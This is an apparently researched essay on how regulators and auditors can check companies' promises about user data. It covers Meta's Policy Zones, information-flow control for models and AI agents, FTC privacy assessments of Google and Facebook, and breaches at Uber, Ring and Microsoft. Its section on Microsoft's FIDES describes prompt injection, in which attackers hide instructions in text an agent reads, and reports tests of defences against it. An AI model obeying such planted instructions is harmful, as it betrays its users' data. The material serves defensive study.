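Two Facebook engineers had testified on a similar question in March 2022, in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the information it had collected about the plaintiffs, but Facebook had mostly supplied what any user could download. A court-appointed special master asked where 55 of the company's subsystems might store personal data. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that he would be surprised if "even a single person"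 could answer conclusively, and that tracing the flows would take several advertising teams, according to Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*. There was often no documentation to consult, and *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has* (Schneier, 2022) quotes Zarashaw as saying that "the code is its own design document often".

The special master also asked how to find which systems contained data that machines had inferred about users. Zarashaw answered "I don't know" (Biddle, 2022, *We Have No Idea Where We Keep All Your Personal Data*). This gap matters especially for AI developers, because their classifiers and models produce large amounts of such derived data.

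Dina El-Kassaby, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company, Meta, told The Intercept (2022) that it was no surprise that a single engineer did not know where all user data was stored. She said the company had made significant investments in privacy, including extensive data controls. Her point about one engineer is fair, but the court needed an answer from the company, and Zarashaw could not name a person or a tool that could provide one.

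### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta has since described a large set of tools for this problem, called Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Its Policy Zones component enforces the restrictions. Meta (2024) explains that ordinary access lists had stopped working at its scale because they required engineers to store data for different purposes in separate datasets, and auditors to recheck the permissions whenever the code changed.

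With Policy Zones, an engineer attaches a label such as MESSAGING_DATA to a dataset, and a central file lists the purposes that the label allows. Before a query runs in Meta's data warehouse, software analyses it to find which tables it reads and writes. The software checks that the query's purpose is allowed and that the output table carries the labels of the inputs. If so, it issues a signed token that the query needs to reach the data. According to Meta (2025), the older permission system checked each read and each write separately, so it could not detect that a query was moving data from one table to another. In web servers, Policy Zones checks flows while the code runs.

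A new rule can break existing products, so engineers first run it in logging mode, which records violations without blocking them. They resolve each violation by labelling the destination, blocking the flow, or "reclassifying" it, which means the label need not follow the data. They then switch the rule to enforcement mode.

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets in its data warehouse and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) uses the company's AI glasses to show how data is tracked into training. Lineage tools follow a user's interactions from the web servers into warehouse tables, then into training jobs and the model versions those jobs save. A training job on protected data starts only if every input dataset is permitted for the job's purpose. An AI developer that promises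 to keep customer chats out of training could use the same check.

Meta acknowledges several gaps. Its query analysis cannot interpret warehouse programs written in general-purpose languages, so for these Meta still relies partly on storing data separately. Engineers can also manually override the labels that a training job inherits. In the 2025 talk *Policy Zones*, Waye, a Meta engineer, listed managing reclassification among the main challenges.

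Lineage tools also have trouble with data that has changed form. One of Meta's tools samples the data entering and leaving a program and looks for matches (Meta, 2025). If a user enters "Buddhist" as a religion and the same word appears in a log, the tool reports a flow with high confidence. If the program logs only the number of religions entered, the tool finds no match and reports a low-confidence flow for a person to review. It would do the same for the enzyme counts in the example above.

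Tracking data flows depends on correct labels. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a column named "age", which may hold a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of such cases, and a language model handles the rest. Rare kinds of sensitive data are easy to miss. One classifier labelled almost everything as non-sensitive and still had high overall accuracy, and Meta found the fault only by measuring performance on each category separately. If the software labels a table of medical chats as ordinary system data, every later check will pass and the records will show no problem.

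All these figures come from Meta, which mentions no outside test of Policy Zones in its posts. A second team at Meta chose the labelling method after comparing it with three alternatives. That choice is encouraging for other engineers, but a regulator could not treat it as independent evidence.

### Why training is the hard step

Most tables depend on a limited number of other tables, so their labels stay informative. But a model depends on everything in its training dataset, so under Denning's rule it must carry the label of every record. If one chat labelled "abuse detection only" slips into a dataset of a billion documents, the rule would allow the company to use the resulting model only to detect abuse.

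Meta's check avoids this problem by keeping forbidden data out of the job. But a company may want to train on restricted data and let only some people benefit from it. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a coding assistant trained on a company's own code, where each employee may read only some of the projects. Training a separate model for every possible combination of m projects would require up to 2ᵐ models.

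They instead trained one small add-on module, called an expert, on each project's data, and left the shared base model unchanged. When an employee types a prompt, the system picks the most relevant experts among those the employee may use and combines their answers. The choice of experts must not depend on forbidden data either. Tiwari and colleagues state the requirement as a form of noninterference. Let a be the set of projects that a user may access, and let D and D′ be two training datasets that are identical for those projects but may differ elsewhere. Then, for every prompt x,

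M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x),

where M_D(a, x) gives the probability of each possible output from the model trained on D.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the loss in performance using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In a test on posts from 50 Reddit forums, ordinary training on all the data reduced the perplexity of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 48%. The modular version reduced it by 38% for users who could access every forum, and by 11.5% for users who could access one. On computer code, ordinary training reduced perplexity by about 75% and the modular version by 44–62%. Replies took at most 1.9% longer when the experts ran in parallel. The models tested are tiny by current standards. The researchers also warn that training an expert for each of millions of users could be prohibitively expensive, so the method suits a company with dozens of business clients better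 than one running a consumer chatbot.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) extends the idea to separate organisations. Each one trains its own expert alongside a frozen public model, without handing over its data, and users of the combined model can leave any expert out. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes private experts that a model uses only for authorised requests. Its guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the weights, the software running the model or the machine it runs on, and that the services checking identities and permissions are trustworthy. An AI developer normally controls all of these, so the method protects clients from each other much better than from the developer.

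### Labels around AI agents

An AI agent decides while it is working which files to open and where to send the results, so analysing its code in advance reveals little about where data will go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which applies taint tracking to the messages an agent reads and the tools it uses. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the labels of the whole prompt. Before the agent sends an email, FIDES can check that every recipient is allowed to read all the data that could have influenced it.

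With only these checks, an agent that read one restricted document would carry that document's label into every later step and soon be unable to do much. FIDES therefore keeps restricted results in named variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the agent needs information about the contents, a second model with no access to tools can read the variable and give a yes-or-no answer, which declassifies at most one bit.

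Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Against a basic agent, 152 attacks succeeded without policy checks and none succeeded with them. The checks also blocked legitimate work, even when nobody was attacking. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents completed using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

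| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, which used variables more skillfully, and current models would probably reduce the loss further. But a better model still cannot complete a task that the rules forbid. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so the loss from protecting customers' chats could be different.

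FIDES doesn't stop indirect flows. Someone who can observe which tools an agent uses may learn something about the restricted data it has read. Full noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then do almost nothing that outsiders might observe.

Later work has confirmed that labels tend to spread too far. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of agents and found that the number of agents and how designers distribute tools among them strongly affect how much useful work the labels block. Better design reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so they concluded that such systems also need declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels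 with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods also slow agents down substantially. *AOHP* (2026) may be the most useful development for an auditor. It is an operating system for agents that tracks private data from step to step and records which source reached which destination.

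### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could begin with the lineage graph, covering every path from stored customer chats to the training jobs of, say, the past year. The graph shows only the flows that the company's tools detected, so inspectors should compare it with records the tools did not produce, such as the storage system's log of which jobs read which files. If a training job read a file that the graph does not connect to that job, the graph is incomplete. The company should also list the systems that its lineage tools do not cover.

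The regulator also needs the rules that define what each label means, which purposes it allows, and who can add or remove it. Inspectors should draw a random sample of tables without a sensitive label, since any missed chats would be there, and examine the contents themselves. They should take extra samples from places where rare kinds of data are likely. They could also pick some past labelling decisions and ask the company to reproduce them. Meta says it has done this for one decision, using stored versions of the evidence and rules.

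The list of exceptions may be the most revealing document, and it is probably shorter than the graph. It should include every reclassified flow, every label that an engineer overrode by hand, and every rule still in logging mode, along with who approved each one and why. Inspectors can compare this list with the releases allowed under the company's public promises. An exception that lets counts of chat topics reach a research team would be much easier to spot in a list of a few hundred exceptions than among billions of connections in a graph.

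Inspectors can test the system with marked records. They open ordinary customer accounts without telling the company which accounts are theirs, and submit chats containing unique random text. Some weeks later, they ask the company to trace those chats, and they search other datasets for the text themselves. They should also ask an engineer to start a training job on a table that contains marked chats, and see whether the software blocks it. They can then repeat the test with a translation, a summary and a table of counts made from the chats, because a system that blocks exact copies may let these through.

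Inspectors need more than one marked chat if the company's tools examine only a sample of the traffic. If a tool checks one request in 1,000, they need about 3,000 marked chats for a 95% chance that it will examine at least one. If inspectors find a marked chat in a dataset that the graph does not connect to the chat log, that is clear evidence that the tracking has failed. Finding none is weaker evidence that the tracking works, because inspectors can search only the datasets they know about.

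## Assessments, attestations and audits

Regulators tend to rely on reports from accounting or consulting firms hired by the company, and seldom plant marked records or inspect lineage graphs themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer privacy, has used such reports to oversee Google since 2011 and Facebook since 2012. Enough has since become public to compare those reports with what both companies were doing at the time.

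### Four kinds of check

People call many of these reports audits, but they differ in who sets the standard and how much the checker tests. These differences matter for claims such as Anthropic's that only approved reviewers can review retained conversations.

A self-report is a company's own statement that it complies. Gray, a former FTC employee, writes in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that FTC privacy orders start with a self-report, which the FTC publishes in full.

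In an assessment, an outside firm evaluates the company. According to a commentary published by IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, the FTC's assessments certify that a company complies with a standard it set for itself.

An attestation engagement is a more formal kind of assessment, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether management's written claims are fairly stated. If Anthropic's managers wrote that the review tool admits only approved staff, the accountant would look for evidence of that. The accountant would not have to check whether an engineer could reach the same conversations through the storage system, because management made no claim about it.

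A law, a regulator or a standards body sets the requirements for an audit against outside criteria. To illustrate how an assessment differs from an audit, a security specialist quoted by Gray says that an assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one.

| Check | Who sets the standard | Typical evidence | What it can reveal |
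|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | Its own statement | What the company claims, in a form a regulator can later hold against it |
| Assessment | An order, a contract or the company | Policies, interviews, some tests | Whether safeguards exist and roughly how they run |
| Attestation engagement | Management, through its written claims | Evidence for each claim | Whether those claims hold, but not what management left out |
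| Audit against outside criteria | A law, regulator or standards body | Samples and direct tests | Failures that the company overlooked or did not mention |

Usage of these terms varies, and Gray classes an attestation as one type of audit. The label matters less than how specific the claims are, since an attestation to sufficiently detailed claims would look much like an audit.

The assessments that customers of AI companies are most likely to come across are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 is an attestation engagement under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, an auditor gives an opinion on the design of a company's controls (its safeguards and procedures) at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. The institute publishes the criteria, but the company describes the system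 under examination, chooses which topics beyond security to include, and selects its own controls.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has a process for identifying risks and dealing with them. Another specialist quoted by Gray compared this to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, because the company decides which risks to document and how to handle them.

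Either certificate is some evidence that an outsider would have trouble breaking into stored chats. But a company whose terms let it train on every conversation could hold both certificates, so a customer who wants to know about training has to check what the report covers.

### The orders against Google and Facebook

The FTC's complaint against Facebook concerned promises much like those of AI developers. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook told users that they could limit who saw their information but still shared it with outside developers whose apps ran on its platform. Facebook settled by accepting an order, which the FTC issued in July 2012. Google had accepted a similar order in 2011. Both companies had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years.

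FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. David Vladeck, who then led the agency's consumer protection work, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. Another official predicted that one audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The wording of the orders required less. Each company's programme had to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and the assessor had to evaluate the programme. Gray summarises the seven points that Google's assessments tested:

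1. Google has a comprehensive written privacy programme.
2. Specific employees work on it.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and tries to reduce them.
4. It has procedures to address the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors whether the programme is effective.
6. It has contracts with third parties that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. It adjusts the programme when its business changes.

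A company could meet all seven points while routinely breaking a specific promise. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), looked for evidence of each one. It confirmed, for example, that Google had a published privacy policy, privacy training for some employees, and a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose. The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long and covered products ranging from search and email to YouTube.

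PwC concluded in that report that Google maintained a comprehensive privacy programme. Less than a year after Google signed its agreement, the FTC sued it for violating the order. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that the FTC acted because The Wall Street Journal had revealed that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC's assessment covered the period the FTC was examining, but Gray found no mention of the Safari problem in the public version.

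PwC also assessed Facebook and gave it favourable opinions in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The last one covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, quotes PwC's conclusion that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' privacy.

The Cambridge Analytica affair overlapped with two of these assessments, as the dates in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) show. An app collected data from as many as 87 million users in 2014, during the period covered by PwC's 2015 opinion. In late 2015, Facebook discovered that the app's developer had broken its rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook therefore knew of a serious failure for more than a year of the period covered by PwC's 2017 opinion.

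### What a clean report would have to establish

A company with a clean report can argue that it has kept its promise, since an independent expert looked for failures and reported none. This argument is sound if the assessor is independent, the criteria match the promise, the tests cover the actual data flows, and any failures reach the regulator.

All of this affects how likely the assessor is to catch a breach, and so how much a regulator can learn from a clean report. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 20% chance that a company is breaking its promise, and the assessor never raises a false alarm. If the assessor would catch nine breaches in ten, a clean report reduces that chance to about 2%. If the assessor would catch only one in ten, a clean report reduces it only to about 18%.

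**Independence.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an "external" auditor as one hired by the organisation it examines, and a "third-party" auditor as one that is not, such as a regulator or a journalist. PwC, which Facebook hired, was an external auditor. In June 2015, the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its assessment had covered the companies Facebook acquired. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and left Facebook to forward it, though it offered to speak to FTC staff directly (included in Facebook, 2015). When the FTC asked again in 2017, PwC replied in a short letter that Facebook's account was consistent with PwC's own report.

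Gray suggested that the FTC could hire and direct the assessors and make the companies pay. An FTC order against Herbalife, a marketing company, gave the agency some of that control by requiring the compliance auditor to get the FTC's approval for its work plan and budget. But being paid by the company doesn't always prevent an assessor from criticising it, since PwC was still working for Facebook when it reached an unfavourable view in 2019.

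PwC tested assertions made by Facebook's management, which in 2015 numbered nine and were supported by 61 controls. The accountants' institute had published detailed criteria called Generally Accepted Privacy Principles. Gray found that Google and Facebook had used their own checklists instead, even though Facebook described the published principles as its benchmark.

A company could also change a test that had gone badly. Facebook gave makers of phones and other devices access to users' profiles, and its first control required these firms to certify how they handled privacy settings. In 2013, PwC noted that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking these certifications. For the next two assessments, Facebook replaced the control with one that required the firms to agree to its data-use policy, and a signed agreement is much easier to produce than proof that a firm keeps to it. MLex,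 citing a 2018 letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden, reports that PwC found no exceptions to the new control.

The criteria also left out many of the promises. In the Safari case, the FTC relied partly on a statement outside Google's official privacy policy. The assessments Gray read did not appear to list or test such statements. An AI regulator would have the same problem, because Anthropic's June 2026 retention terms are in a Help Center article. An assessor who read only the main privacy policy might never test them.

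Gray says a map of where personal data goes is usually the key part of a privacy audit, but saw no sign of one in the public versions of the assessments. PwC wrote that it had tested Google's controls through inquiry, observation, inspection and examination. In accounting, "inquiry" can mean asking employees whether management's claims are true. A congressional staff member told MLex that assessments check whether new employees attend training, but not whether they then follow the rules.

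Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the redactions may cover some of the missing tests. They probably don't cover a full map of Facebook's data, given its engineers' 2022 testimony. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair. According to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026), he found that Facebook had promised a thorough investigation of apps while knowing it could not carry one out, largely because it kept poor records and had not vetted developers before giving them access. Meta says it will appeal.

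A warning in a report is of little use if nobody follows it up. PwC's 2013 warning about device makers reached the FTC, but Facebook kept giving these companies access to data that users had marked as private. The public learned about it from The New York Times in 2018. Whether the access broke the FTC's order was disputed, because Facebook classed the companies as service providers, which the order exempted.

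Under Facebook's 2012 order, the FTC received the later assessments only if it asked for them. Outsiders, who might also have found problems, saw only redacted versions. The FTC did challenge the assessments submitted by Upromise, a savings programme for college costs. In 2017, it alleged that they were too narrow, and it then required advance approval of their scope and design. A clean report can also help a company. In a case against the identity-protection company LifeLock, one FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

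*Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016), by Chris Jay Hoofnagle of Berkeley, examines the assessments of Google and of TRENDnet, which makes internet-connected cameras. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argued that many people in policy wrongly believe assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, which lets both the FTC and the companies present them as effective. He added that this also affects other countries, because regulators there rely on the FTC's oversight. By 2019, Vladeck himself had second thoughts about the orders, telling MLex that "we probably would write them differently".

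### What the 2019 order changed

In June 2019, PwC sent Facebook its fourth assessment of the company, covering the two years to that February. PwC could not complete its examination, but wrote that if it had, it would have found that the privacy controls were not working well enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The assessment criticised, among other things, how Facebook authorised developers, vetted new products, trained its staff and handled privacy incidents.

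By then, the FTC had been investigating for more than a year. It is hard to know whether Facebook's controls had deteriorated since 2017 or PwC had begun to examine them more strictly. PwC blamed both the design of the incident procedure and the way employees carried it out, and the design fault may well have existed before 2017.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The complaint alleged that Facebook had misrepresented how much control users had over their data and what data it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain an adequate privacy programme. The order took effect in April 2020 and changed the assessor's role and the company's duties.

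| Subject | Rule in the 2019 order |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions |
| Appointment | Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor |
| Honesty | Facebook may not mislead the assessor and must hand over all relevant privacy information |
| Scope | The programme extends to services that share Facebook users' data, including WhatsApp and Instagram |
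| New products | Facebook must carry out and document a privacy review before each launch or change |
| Incidents | Facebook must report any that compromise the data of 500 or more users |
| Personal liability | Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify compliance, and face penalties for false certificates |

The rule on evidence addressed the main weakness of attestation. In its announcement, the FTC (2019) described the tests as "independent fact-gathering, sampling, and testing", and in a fact sheet it told the assessor to "look under the hood". The rule on scope closed another gap. PwC had confirmed in a 2015 letter that its assessment excluded affiliates that Facebook ran independently, although it tested some controls where those companies' products connected with Facebook's. The FTC's majority noted in a statement defending the settlement (FTC, 2019) that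 the board committee also had to meet the assessor without management present. Both Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough.

Facebook chose a new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved it. Protiviti's first report, which was 230 pages long, covered October 2020 to April 2021. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reports that Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, and stated that it had not relied on management's assertions. Protiviti found the programme's overall structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC's 2023 account of the gaps cites about 1,000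 numbered paragraphs of its preliminary findings.

The public can read very little about these gaps because redactions hide the details of each one. Swift explains that, under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the FTC generally has to accept a company's view of which information is confidential. Outsiders know that Protiviti found serious problems but often can't tell which promises they affected.

Supporters of assessments argue that they have value beyond the reports, because to pass, a company has to appoint people, write procedures and keep records that it might otherwise never have created. Facebook's privacy chief, Michel Protti, told the FTC that the order had been a "watershed moment", with large investments in compliance. A person involved in the work told Swift that the company had discarded its old programme and built a new one.

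Protti had an obvious interest in praising the programme, but Facebook's handling of phone numbers is a more specific example. The 2019 complaint alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature without telling users that it also used them for advertising. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the company has since created procedures to keep such numbers out of ad targeting. An inspector can test this use restriction by registering a number for security and then trying to reach that account with an advertisement aimed at the number.

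Protiviti's report is the best evidence that stricter rules work, since a firm Facebook had chosen found and reported serious failings. But the assessor, the rules and public scrutiny all changed within about two years, so the report can't show which change mattered most. Records a company creates for an assessor can also help a later investigator, even if the assessor misses what is in them.

### The 2023 action and its outcome so far

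In May 2023, the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. It cited Protiviti's findings and alleged that Facebook had broken two promises. Facebook had announced in April 2018 that developers would lose access to a user's private data if the user had not opened the developer's app for 90 days, but it kept sharing the data in some cases until June 2020. Facebook had also promised that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let unapproved contacts into some group chats and video calls.

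Reading a policy would not have revealed either problem. A tester could have opened an account, left an app unused for 91 days and checked whether the app's developer could still retrieve new data. The tester could also have used Messenger Kids on an Android phone to start a group chat between two contacts who were not approved to talk to each other. Because the data sharing and the coding errors affected only some cases, the tester would have needed to try many combinations of apps, devices and features.

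The proposal would stop Meta, formerly Facebook, from profiting from the data of users under 18. According to the FTC, it would also stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps. The assessor's conclusions would then have immediate consequences, but the assessor would also face far more pressure, since a firm that Meta pays could delay a launch worth billions of dollars.

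Meta contests both the allegations and the FTC's power to change the order. At a hearing before the commissioners in November 2024, its lawyer said that it "vigorously" disputed the facts, according to the transcript published by the FTC (2024). The dispute over who can change the order has lasted for years:

- In March 2024, an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding and found that none of Meta's five constitutional challenges was likely to succeed, Fortune (2024) reports.
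- After the November 2024 hearing, the commissioners decided that they had the authority to modify the order, in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*.
- In May 2025, the appeals court told a federal judge, who had ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, to look at the matter again, according to Perlman (2025), in *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*.
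- In April 2026, the government asked the lower court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceeding, as described in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening of* (2026).

Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer also told the judge that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Almost five years after Protiviti submitted its first report, the two sides were still arguing about whether the FTC could act on it in this way.

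### What an AI auditor would need to see

According to *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy* (Yuan and Swift, 2026), the FTC's dispute with Meta could lead to a ban on Meta using minors' personal data to train AI. An outside assessor would then have to check whether Meta, one of the world's largest AI developers, was complying with the ban.

Cen and Alur argue that AI auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send a system any input and see its output, but not how it works inside. This protects trade secrets and lets auditors use the same test on different models. It also produces evidence that clearly comes from the system itself, unlike a company's description of it. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access can't show whether developers follow good practice, and they would add more access depending on what the auditor has to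 establish. But they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary.

Their minimum suits questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hiring program disadvantages women. A promise to keep minors' messages out of training concerns what happened before the model existed, and the model's answers may not reveal whether the company kept it. To check, the auditor would also need the company's lineage records, labelling rules and list of exceptions.

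The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model for auditor independence. It requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms against duties set out in the law, so the platforms don't write the criteria. Cen and Alur note that a platform can't use the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. However, the platform still hires the auditor.

Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test, in which a presumption stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The presumption determines who has to prove what. PwC needed only a "reasonable basis" for accepting Facebook's claims, and written policies often counted as evidence. A regulator could instead presume that a training job used customer chats until the company accounted for every file the job had read, so missing records would count against the company.

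## How broken promises came to light

An audit provides assurance, meaning evidence that a company is keeping its promise, whereas detection means finding a breach that has happened. A company can have plenty of assurance while a breach goes undetected, as when PwC gave Facebook favourable opinions during the Cambridge Analytica affair. In six documented cases from 2014 to 2025, somebody eventually detected a problem, and the record shows roughly who found it, how, and how long it took.

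### WhatsApp and Twitter

In August 2014, Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. It told the Commission twice, in the notification form and in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably and automatically match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts. The Commission approved the purchase in October.

In August 2016, WhatsApp published new terms that allowed its users' phone numbers to be linked with their Facebook identities. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2017) announced a €110 million fine after finding that, contrary to what Facebook had told the Commission, automatic matching was already possible in 2014 and Facebook staff knew it. The false statement had not affected the merger's approval, because the Commission had also analysed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible. A regulator that cannot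 check a claim can protect its decision in the same way, by asking whether it would decide differently if the claim were false.

The European Commission had seldom punished false statements in merger cases. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017), its largest previous fine for such a statement was €50,000.

Twitter broke a use restriction when it let advertisers target users with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected to secure their accounts. Advertisers matched these details against their own customer lists. According to the FTC, more than 140 million users supplied phone numbers or email addresses between 2014 and 2019. The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations* dates the practice from May 2013 to September 2019. A 2011 FTC order had already prohibited Twitter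 from misrepresenting its privacy practices. Twitter disclosed the practice in 2019 and agreed to pay the $150 million penalty in 2022. An outsider could have found it years earlier with the same advertising test that would show whether Facebook misuses phone numbers given for security.

### Uber and Ring

In November 2014, journalists reported that an Uber executive had suggested investigating the personal lives of critical reporters, and that an internal company tool called "God View" displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded that data security specialists were closely monitoring and auditing staff access to accounts "on an ongoing basis".

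The FTC's *Complaint* describes how this monitoring lapsed. Uber built an automated system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to cover thousands of workers. Around August 2015, it stopped using the system and began developing another. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up alerts promptly. For about the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of selected high-profile users, such as its own executives, and looked into other staff access only when an employee reported a colleague. Uber kept the promise on its website throughout.

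ITPro's *Uber submits to privacy audits for 20 years* reports that the FTC announced its case in 2017 and that Uber accepted 20 years of privacy audits. The FTC later added a second matter to its complaint, a breach that Uber discovered only because an attacker announced it. In November 2016, while the FTC was investigating the security of Uber's cloud storage, the attacker contacted Uber, claimed to have broken into its databases and demanded money. The stolen files held about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber paid the attackers $100,000 and did not tell the FTC for a year.

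Ring, a home security camera maker that Amazon bought in 2018, had even weaker controls. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the FTC alleges that until September 2017 every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could open every customer's videos. A staff handbook forbade misuse, but between June and August 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts.

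The complaint describes four later incidents. In one, a contractor built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems to try to reach customer videos. A whistleblower reported another in August 2020, telling Ring that a former employee had given people cameras and secretly watched the recordings until September 2019. According to the FTC, Ring learned of all five incidents because people happened to report them.

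In January 2019, the press reported on Ring staff's access to videos. A year later, Ring told US senators that it had fired four employees for improper access, according to TechSpot. Ring denies breaking the law and told The Hill that it had dealt with the issues itself, well before the FTC's inquiry. It did narrow access in stages between September 2017 and February 2019. But Ring couldn't use the new restrictions to find out who had watched videos before then, and the FTC alleges that it had no basic monitoring until February 2019.

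### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. In July 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped to maintain the department's Microsoft cloud systems for nearly a decade. To meet the citizenship rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer opened a request, met an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government system.

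The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script called "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft replied that its foreign workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had further monitoring. Nobody has shown that any of the engineers attacked or spied on the government.

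Microsoft also maintained that it had told the government about escorts. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan described "escorted access" for "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

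Kratos, an assessor that Microsoft hired and paid, checked the company's compliance every year. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not to federal officials. Kratos denies that clients pay for the outcome they want and says it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately. It did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

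Several insiders had objected long before the article. A project manager at Lockheed Martin, which supplied contacts to hire the first escorts, was sceptical from the start. One escort repeatedly raised concerns with Microsoft over several years. In 2024, Tom Schiller, who had worked briefly for an escort contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. An inspector general's office interviewed him and three other people, closed the case in August and passed the information to management.

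Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's cloud the same month the story was published, and the Defense Department ordered an investigation and a new third-party audit. ProPublica reports that in September the department began requiring a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. In December, Congress's ban on access from China and other adversarial countries became law (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). Reporters had also found a similar arrangement in a Microsoft cloud used by the Justice Department and other civilian agencies, so Microsoft's first correction had covered only the Pentagon.

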